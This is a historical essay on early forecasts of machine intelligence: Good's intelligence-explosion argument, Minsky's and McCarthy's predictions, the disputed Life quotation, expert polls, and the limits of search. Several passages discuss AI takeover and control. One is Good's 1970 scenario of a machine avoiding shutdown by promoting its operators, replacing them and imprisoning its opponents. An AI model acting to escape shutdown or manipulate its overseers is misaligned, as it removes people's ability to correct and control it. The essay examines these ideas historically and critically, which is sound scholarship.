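Good found it hard to tell from the publications what experiments Rosenblatt had done. A perceptron seemed able to distinguish shapes in the left half of the grid from shapes in the right half, and "there was a rumour that it could distinguish squares from circles". Good saw how the rumour might be true, since after seeing many squares, the machine would probably meet a new one that covered nearly the same points as an earlier one. Recognizing squares this way requires many association units and examples,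 but no grasp of what makes a shape square, so success would be weak evidence that the machine had formed a concept.

The mathematics had more serious problems. Rosenblatt wanted theorems showing that certain kinds of perceptron tend to end up separating classes usefully. Good had heard secondhand that Rosenblatt had told a symposium that his new mathematical work replaced the old and was also incorrect. Good didn't quote the theorems exactly, because Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn them all. He said Rosenblatt's main contributions so far included choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity, which had helped bring in a $100,000 grant.

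Even so, Good thought the project reasonable and wanted mathematicians to work on it. He also supported the programs for logic, geometry and chess. He guessed that efficient intelligent machines would combine the two approaches, with a general-purpose computer for the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed and partly random networks for the rest.

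## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1970

Good ended his IBM lecture with a much larger forecast than anything in Simon's address. A British statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, he had been thinking about machine intelligence for years. In a review of a book by Turing's critic Hartree, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". He added that if future machines could think for themselves, the machines of 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently, because thinking was a matter of finding the right program.

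In December 1958 Good argued that once people had a good enough machine, which might cost $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

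The lecture also describes self-improvement within a single machine. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and a machine can learn to improve that too, and so on. But the machine has to be able to recognize an improvement. Statisticians had a formula for judging how well a program had sorted points into clusters. Good had nothing comparable for most other tasks, and suggested that the machine should favour simple hypotheses. Ashby's amplifier had the same difficulty, because it needed a requirement that a machine could check.

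### The critical size

Good expected the change to be sudden. He thought it probable that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". There would then be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Turing had applied the concept of critical size, which comes from nuclear physics, to ideas multiplying in a mind, and von Neumann had applied it to machines that build more complex machines. Good also applied it to usefulness. In his view, small artificial brains would have no practical value, there would be no warning from them, and the first useful one could soon design its successor.

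This works only if machines become useful at about the same size at which they become able to design better machines, and the lecture gives no reason to expect that. Nearly every adult can do useful work, but hardly any can design a computer. Neural networks also became useful when they were far too small to design machines. By the late 1990s, banks were using small networks to read the amounts on cheques.

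Good drew sensible practical advice from the argument. Programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers had already had limited success, and he thought work on them was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. But if those programs could become useful gradually, then only brain-like machines had a critical size, and the sudden change was much less certain than he made it sound.

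### From a lizard to Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) tried to show how people might build the first machine. The paper appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited and subtitled "an anthology of partly-baked ideas". Minsky was one of the collection's consultants.

Good argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so most of the work must lie in getting as far as a small lizard. If engineers could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. By spending a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton, or better. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design one that was larger and far more economical.

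The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. Lizards were never selected for playing draughts, and by 1962 Samuel's program could beat Samuel at the game, while no machine could get about and feed itself as a lizard does. The claim that the step from an ordinary baby to Newton is small has better support. Newton's brain followed much the same plan as everyone else's and can't have needed much more energy to grow, so the difference between ordinary ability and genius may well come from a small change. But an engineer still wouldn't know which change to make.

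After this point, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month. A note explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, which is the closest he came to giving a growth rate. He used the word "exponentially" in the same paper for the growth he expected in ordinary human work on AI over the next eight years or so. The description of the explosion itself as exponential comes from later writers.

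Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful", able to retrieve information, translate, and write music and poetry that would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. In that case, his main hope for an explosion was specially bred human geniuses. But he thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling. People might not be cleverer because brains above a certain size are impossible to organize, but he preferred physical explanations. Neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a larger head might make people top-heavy. Neither limit would apply to a machine. This is a decent argument that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how fast a machine would improve beyond that level.

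The book's associate editor, Alan James Mayne, added a dissenting note in brackets. He thought some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. His example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the point applies equally to designing a better machine.

### The argument of 1965

The version that people quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 and based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of this long paper is about memory, meaning and the statistics of information retrieval, and the intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities,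 the machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo has called this "a simple and elegant proof". It is closer to a sketch of one. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

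1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be far better at it than any person.
3. A designer that much better than people can improve on the machine that people built.
4. The improved machine will itself be a better designer, and so will each one after it.
5. The improvements will not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next.
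6. The time and money needed to build, test and teach each machine will not hold up the process.
7. The machines will be willing to do the work.

Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outperforms everyone at all intellectual work also outperforms them at designing machines. This follows from Good's definition, but the definition is so demanding that any machine meeting it would already be far beyond human intelligence before it had designed anything. The hard question is then whether people can build the first such machine, which Good doesn't address in this paragraph.

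The definition also compares the machine only with people, so it doesn't directly follow that the machine could design something better than itself. But people designed the first machine, so a much better designer ought to be able to improve on their work. This argument is persuasive if the first machine owes its intelligence to skilled design, but Good expected it to owe a lot to education. Its makers would choose the parameters of a network, which would then develop largely through experience. If they don't fully understand why their machine works, they may have left a great deal for a better designer to fix, or they may have been lucky and left very little.

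Good also treated machine design as a single ability. In practice, designing machines includes inventing circuits, finding materials, working out rules for learning and deciding which experiments to run. The first ultraintelligent machine has all these skills by definition, but its successor may not improve on all of them. A machine with twice the speed and memory is better by any ordinary standard, but it may have no better ideas about how machines should learn. The skill that improves least will then limit the next round of design.

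The assumption about the size of the improvements matters most. If each machine is 10 per cent better at design than the one before, then after a hundred rounds the latest machine is nearly 14,000 times as good as the first. If instead the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the last, the machines keep getting better for ever, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's statement that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" is true in both cases, but only the first produces an explosion, and he gave no reason to expect that pattern.

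Physical delays could slow the loop even if good ideas keep coming. If people need a year to design a machine and another year to build and teach it, a designer that thinks a million times faster cuts the first year to about half a minute. The cycle still takes a year, so progress only doubles in speed. Good expected his first machine to need experiments to find the right design, and then an education like a child's. He had a partial answer to these delays, since the machine in his 1962 paper designs a far more economical successor, and a clever enough machine might also find ways to build and teach faster. A machine that improves only its own programming, as he had imagined in 1951, would not have to wait for new hardware. But his 1965 argument works only if the delays shrink along with the thinking time, and he doesn't mention them there.

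Of the argument's unstated premises, Good discussed only one, that the machine would be willing to design a better machine. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so even a selfish machine might take part.

Good was more worried about control. His proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is circular, because they would have to trust its advice before they had any control. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good did not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea, and argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to Good's famous paragraph but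 overlooks that he had raised the possibility of extermination in 1958. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser writing as lukeprog, quotes a 1970 passage in which Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

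### What a brain would cost

B. V. Bowden, who had worked on early British computers, said on television in August 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because the usual way of producing human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

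The guess about double the cost extrapolates well beyond the step from a baby to Newton. Newton's brain existed and was made of the usual materials, but an ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass Newton at physics and every other expert at their own subject. No brain has ever done that, so there is nothing to base the price on.

Good based his cost estimates for the first machine on the number of neurons in the brain. In 1962 he assumed about ten billion in the human cortex, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, puts the resulting cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 Good suggested that $100 billion might pay for simulating every neuron of a brain at $10 each. At the same price,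 the modern count of 86 billion neurons, which Muehlhauser cites, would bring the total to $860 billion.

Good knew that the number of neurons was an uncertain measure of intelligence. According to a source he cited, a whale has about three times as many as a human, and he joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. In 1958 he had listed the huge number of neurons in the human cortex as an argument against an artificial brain arriving soon, and remarked that the chimpanzee has almost as many. If so, most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lies in how the neurons are organized, and a price per neuron leaves out the cost of discovering that organization.

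The expected speed of computers supported Good's argument. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing, and Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which would make them a million times faster. Commercial processors reached that rate in about 2000. He also argued in 1958 that natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", while people can control artificial selection intelligently. He conceded that evolution had operated for a very long time and over a very wide area.

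To judge whether an ultraintelligent machine was worth the money, Good used an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million, then about $280 million). That is less than a three-hundredth of the $100 billion he had just mentioned.

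With so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would seem to justify spending the millikeynes. But Good also admitted that the machine's value might be negative, since it could make the human race redundant. A small chance of gaining a megakeynes justifies building the machine only if there isn't a similar chance of losing one.

### The machine he had in mind

Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once, because he did not expect raw speed to be enough. By his figures, the cortex has about five billion neurons, so a computer that updated one artificial neuron per pulse, at a billion pulses a second, would take five seconds to update them all. The cortex can do this in about a thousandth of a second because its neurons work at the same time. The computer would therefore be about 5,000 times too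 slow, even without counting the thousands of connections each neuron has. Good left open the possibility that a machine with more reliable components could need less parallelism.

Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network. To avoid wiring all the connections, he suggested giving the units tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two units tuned to the same frequency would be connected, and better tuning would strengthen the connection. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. During training, a connection that helped to fire or inhibit a neuron would have a small chance of moving up one step, and one that went unused for long enough would have a small chance of moving down one. Good wanted these chances to be small because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

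The machine would also need to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good thought that natural language, or something like it, might be essential to scientific imagination. He did not think anyone had to solve the problems of meaning first, because a network might learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

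Good was wrong about the radio links, but much of the rest was a better guess than most of his contemporaries made. The language models that passed Turing's threshold in 2025 are very large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware. They learned language without anyone first working out a theory of meaning, although they did so mainly by predicting text, with reinforcement coming later. Good was right about much of the method but wrong about the date, so a forecaster who foresees how a machine will work may still misjudge when it will be built.

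### The dates

Good gave four forecasts in twelve years, for targets that were not quite the same:

| Text | Target | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture of December 1958, issued in 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1988), if it happens within 100 years | $100 million for a machine that can design a better one |
| 1962 paper | A machine at Newton's level or better, and the explosion | 1978 | About $50 million to $5 billion |
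| 1965 paper | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not within the twentieth century | $100 billion to simulate every neuron |
| 1970 paper | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus ten years | |

Good thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that people would develop the artificial brain within a hundred years, and his first forecast, of twenty years, applied only if they did. He supported this guess with the considerations about neurons, speed and evolution, but he did not calculate it from them.

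He kept to that date at first, since twenty years from the end of 1958 is the end of 1978, the year he named in 1962. His 1965 forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000, sounds more cautious but is compatible with a best guess of 1978. His estimate clearly changed in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and put the machine within a few decades. Muehlhauser found a more exact date in the text, about 1994, which is sixteen years later than the one Good gave in 1962.

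The last of Good's ranges ended in 2004, and nobody had built a machine that met his definition by then. One failure can't refute a claim that something is more probable than not, but his successive ranges and dates allowed for much less delay than occurred.

### Minsky's version, and who else believed it

Minsky described a similar process in September 1966, in a passage that Scientific American reprinted fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He wrote that a program could not improve itself substantially unless it understood, at least roughly, how it solved problems and could recognize when it had found something better. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do both. Once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a "rapid evolutionary process" would begin. He left open whether people could keep control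 of the results, or would want to.

Good's cycle of self-improvement starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone. Minsky's could start much earlier, with a program that understands only itself, and would need no new hardware. The first improvement therefore looks easier in Minsky's version, but there is less reason to expect further ones, because a program with a rudimentary understanding of itself may find a few improvements and then get stuck, whereas an ultraintelligent machine has every skill a designer could need.

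Minsky thought that the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. "Not quite" understates the gap, since by Minsky's own account programs were still below a threshold like von Neumann's. The extract in Scientific American doesn't say when programs would cross it.

In 1965 Good called it "curious" that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. He was largely right. Many people had imagined machines that outdo their makers, but far fewer had described machines that design better machines. The novelist Samuel Butler, one of the first group, called in 1863 for the destruction of every machine before machines became our masters. lukeprog credits von Neumann with coming very close to Good's point in lectures of 1949, where he said that above a critical size the production of ever more complex automata could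 become "explosive", but those lectures were not in print until 1966. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) listed earlier discussions of the question and named only Turing, von Neumann and Good from before 1980. Their list is incomplete, since it leaves out Minsky's article, but the group was clearly small.

Other scientists and journalists of the 1960s usually discussed whether machines would overtake people, but not whether those machines would then design better ones. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told the readers of *Fortune* that if the computer ever surpassed human brainpower, its judgements would be superior too. Shannon considered the possibility in 1963. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he judged from the "I.Q. level" of existing machines, and the difficulty of programming problems of any generality, that this bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross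 it at all". Good's argument did not answer Shannon's doubt about generality, because Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as fully general.

Designers and film-makers were more receptive. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an essay for designers of everything from toys to cities, quoted Minsky's sentence about a rapid evolutionary process and treated the idea seriously. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer named HAL turns against its crew.

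In 1970, Good proposed an association to consider the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. lukeprog quotes his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980. Good thought this worth doing even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, because the repercussions, good or bad, would be enormous.

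## How soon human-level machines were expected, and by whom, 1960 to 1973

Good's dates were mostly for machines far beyond human ability. The best-known date for a merely human-level machine is Simon's. In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That gave a deadline of 1980 to a claim that he had placed only in "a visible future" in 1957. (Simon reprinted the essay in a book in 1965, so some accounts make the deadline 1985.)

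On its own, the sentence sounds like a forecast that people would run out of work. But Muehlhauser went back to the essay and found that Simon expected people to keep their jobs, because of comparative advantage. This is the economic principle that a task should go to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose a firm has one machine and one worker, who can do either of two tasks at these rates:

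| | Invoices per hour | Repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 3 |
| Worker | 10 | 2 |

The machine is better at both tasks. The firm needs two repairs an hour and wants to process as many invoices as it can. If the machine does the repairs, they take 40 minutes, which leaves it time for 20 invoices. The worker processes another 10, for a total of 30. If the worker does the repairs instead, the machine can process 60. So the firm processes twice as many invoices by giving the repairs to the worker, even though the worker is slower at them.

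Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough surroundings (such as driving earth-moving equipment), some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's more famous ones about AI.

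Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level machine intelligence. This reason is weak, because comparative advantage applies even when the machine can do everything the worker can, as in the example. Simon could have meant "any work" literally. He began the sentence with "technologically", which suggests that he did, and that he thought many jobs would stay with people only because machines had better uses. The passage does show that he did not expect mass unemployment by 1980.

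The principle is less comforting than it sounds, though, because it doesn't cover wages. If the firm can rent a second machine for $15 an hour, the worker's two repairs are worth at most $10, the price of 40 minutes of machine time. If the rent falls to $1.50 an hour, they are worth at most $1.

### Minsky, McCarthy and a sceptical listener

Minsky's dates were looser. He wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, so measured by his own lifetime, the deadline was 55 years away. By 1967 he was more definite, convinced that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline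 fell between 1992 and 1997.

Minsky and McCarthy also argued their case at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, had given a lecture on what computers could and could not do, after admitting that he was no expert on them. McCarthy told him that his picture was static and based on the computers of the time. Minsky said that the IBM 704 was already solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it solved in 1958 or 1959. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A good smartphone of 2015 did about 2.9 million times as many calculations per second as the 704. Minsky also bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a human.

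Pierce replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" He said he enjoyed the speculation, but nobody could prove that something would not happen in the future. Bellman had made the same complaint about Simon and Newell, but it was fairer here because Minsky had not given Pierce any dates.

McCarthy may have had a much earlier date in mind. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible" goal. Moravec was writing twenty-five years later and had not been at Stanford in 1963, so his account is weak evidence for the exact figure of ten years. The account does fit McCarthy's recollection in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

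### The *Life* article

The shortest forecast is also the least reliable. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

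The quotation makes all three assumptions: a fully general machine, a deadline between 1973 and 1978, and rapid self-improvement. But the self-improvement differs from Good's, because this machine improves by studying rather than by redesigning itself. A person of average ability does not become a genius after a few months of study. The prediction therefore holds only if the machine learns far faster than people do and its design does not severely limit what it can learn, and the quotation gives no reason to expect either.

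Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, had spent a lot of time with Darrach and said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor as it looked for a block, but Raphael said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers throughout his visit.

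The article also misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that the robot, with the right equipment and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Minsky may still have said something of the kind. The idea that machines would improve very quickly after some threshold was certainly his, since he had published a version of it in 1966. It is harder to believe that he expected a machine to read Shakespeare as early as 1973. Only three years earlier he had allowed a generation for such progress, and Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine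 that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

The quotation is good evidence of what *Life* told its readers about AI, but historians should not count it as Minsky's forecast. The same applies to the claim that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", which also depends on Darrach's reporting.

### The cautious voices

In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group on the future needs of the US Air Force, which estimated that machines would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance on their own until 1980. Simon's deadline was also 1980, but for a far greater achievement. Licklider was more interested in the years before then, when people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He allowed five years to develop this partnership and fifteen to use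 it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", and his case for the partnership did not depend on the number.

Shannon spoke on the same panel as Pierce. He accepted Turing's argument that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, with reservations about speed and the lack of an exact description to work from. He suspected that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which no single component has a simple job. Such a machine might be very hard to invent. He expected suitable hardware within about ten years, so he thought the date depended on a theoretical discovery, and he did not guess when it would come.

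Shannon recalled a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had placed computer scientists by how closely they thought machines resembled brains. Moore had put him slightly on the believers' side. In 1963 Shannon predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He also warned that most prophecies are too conservative because people tend to extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. He had this error in mind when he wrote, in the same article, that machines smarter than people were a long way off.

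By April 1972 McCarthy had also become cautious. He told a colleague that human-level machines would take five to 500 years, because researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries and had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems. He gave a reporter the same range in 1977, and Muehlhauser could find no earlier source for it. McCarthy told the reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

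McCarthy did not say how probability was spread over his range of five to 500 years, so the range alone gives little idea of how soon he expected success. If every year in the range is equally likely, the chance of success within twenty years is about 3 per cent. If every doubling of the waiting time is equally likely, so that five to ten years has the same chance as fifty to a hundred, the chance is 30 per cent.

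But he kept the other two assumptions. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, and he expected a machine equal to a human to become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computer. This route past the human level is simpler than Good's, because engineers only have to run the same program on better hardware, as they already did with other programs every few years.

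### What groups of experts expected

These were all prominent people, so their statements cannot show what most researchers thought. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND study that was the first large attempt to collect expert opinion on the long-term future of technology. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This is meant to prevent the most senior or most persuasive person from deciding the result, as can happen in a face-to-face discussion.

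Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for six panels, one of them on automation. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per round. In the report's worked example, from the panel on scientific breakthroughs, respondents divided the probability of each development among several future periods. The organizers then calculated the year by which each person thought it had an even chance of happening. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

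Such medians could be unstable. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 between two rounds, after the organizers reworded the question. Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of the change came from the new wording, because the group of respondents had also changed.

The respondents thought automation could cause serious social upheavals, and almost all accepted that legislation would be necessary. But the study was badly suited to predicting when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Gordon and Helmer said that it could not be counted on to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on developments that people could extrapolate from the present. If Shannon and McCarthy were right that the field needed a fundamental discovery, the study's method would miss it.

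A poll taken in 1972 asked about human-level machines directly. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level:

| Estimate | Share of respondents |
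|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27 per cent |
| 20 to 50 years | 32 per cent |
| More than 50 years | 42 per cent |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The median respondent therefore expected such a system between 1992 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary by a project that studies AI forecasts, says that almost everyone expected to wait more than twenty years. That can be true only if most of the 27 per cent chose exactly twenty years and hardly anyone chose less. On that reading, almost nobody in the field expected such a system within fifteen years, let alone the three to eight given in *Life*.

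Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that these researchers do not seem especially optimistic, since almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proved wrong. That count was correct in 2015, but the fifty-year deadline passed in 2022 without a machine that most people would call human-level, so only the 42 per cent who chose more than fifty years can still be right.

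Michie's article gives few details of how the poll was done, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran it himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie reported that, of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

Michie treated the poll only as a sample of opinion and said there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop. He listed seven abilities an intelligent system should have, including making plans, recovering from errors and learning from past failures. Each one existed in some experimental program, and he thought a primitive system with all seven was not very far off. But the ability he considered most central, generalizing from examples, was the one researchers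 understood least. He left the time it would take to get from a primitive system to a near-human one as a separate question.

Other specialists were also cautious by then. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts in a Delphi study when particular products would appear. Their paper, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, described machines as "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable to human thought.

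### Why the famous dates were so short

Fast early results are the best-supported explanation for the optimism, because the optimists cited them themselves. Simon and Newell had pointed to the speed of research in 1957. Minsky told Pierce about the tenfold improvement on the IBM 704, though this could help set a date only if someone knew how many more such improvements were needed. In 1967 Minsky supported his "generation" forecast with a list of machines that could learn games and handle some mathematics and ordinary language. The results impressed newcomers as well. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". He recalled that when he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

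Many researchers also seem to have believed that people would soon understand how the mind works. The journalist Harvey Newquist wrote in 1994 that most of them had considered their ignorance of human thinking a minor problem that they would overcome within a few years. He made this judgement long afterwards, but it fits the Dartmouth conjecture and Simon's prediction about psychology.

Michie explained well how intelligent people could make this mistake. He argued that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects, having practised for most of their waking lives. They no longer notice the skill, so they assume the task is simple. He contrasted the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with a machine that could go down to the tobacconist's and back. A few equations describe everything that matters for guiding the spacecraft, but the other machine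 may have to deal with blocked stairs or a locked front door. He wrote that research in robotics was "a swift and certain cure" for thinking such things easy. Simon had partly avoided the mistake in 1960, when he expected work in rough surroundings to be left to people.

The evidence on funding is more mixed. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He was in a position to know, but his admission is about what researchers said in public and doesn't show what they believed. Minsky and McCarthy were just as optimistic when they argued with Pierce, who was not funding their work.

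The need for funding could also lead researchers to play down the future. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como on the social implications of machine intelligence, which McCarthy and Michie attended. She argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, and that threats to their funding were one motive. McCarthy planned to give his range of five to 500 years there and to say that policy on human-level AI could wait. He may have believed both, but such a wide range was also convenient for researchers worried about their funding.

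Finally, optimists may have been more likely to publish their forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention when human-level machines might arrive, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The 1972 poll gives this some support, since nearly three quarters of the respondents chose dates more than twenty years away, which was longer than Simon had predicted. But by then the field had been through more than fifteen years of work and several disappointments. Nobody took a similar poll in 1960, and apart from Shannon, Muehlhauser found no early AI scientist who had put such doubts in print.

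## The critics and the limits of general methods, 1960 to 1988

The forecasts of the 1960s assumed that methods that solved small problems would also solve large ones. The General Problem Solver (GPS) had handled ten kinds of puzzle with one procedure. But a method that works on every subject cannot use facts about any one of them, so it has to search, and search becomes unmanageable sooner than most people expect.

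### Why search runs out

In a typical chess position, the player to move has about 35 legal moves. Each allows about 35 replies, so there are about 1,225 possible sequences of two moves. For four moves, two by each side, there are about 1.5 million sequences, and every further move multiplies the number by about 35. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The table shows how long a complete search would take at 200 million positions a second, roughly the speed of Deep Blue in 1997.

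| Moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 160 days |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 535 years |

Faster hardware helps only a little. A computer a thousand times as fast can look less than two moves further ahead in the same time.

Programmers found a shortcut that reduces the search without losing accuracy. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a different move would lose the queen to one particular reply, it can reject that second move without examining the other replies. If the program happens to consider the best moves first, this cuts a search of eight moves from 2.3 trillion lines to about 3 million. But the number of lines still grows exponentially, so the program can search only about twice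 as far ahead before the number again becomes too large.

Heuristics can cut the search further, but they can also discard the right answer. A program that considers only the five most promising moves in each position has 390,625 lines to examine over eight moves, but the winning move may not be among the five. In 1955 Newell worried about queen sacrifices, which are usually bad moves but sometimes excellent ones, and suggested that a program should occasionally look for them at random. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the program should look for them in the positions where they are relevant. He was right, but recognizing those positions takes knowledge of chess, which doesn't help a program translate Russian. Programmers could often make a search efficient only by making the program less general.

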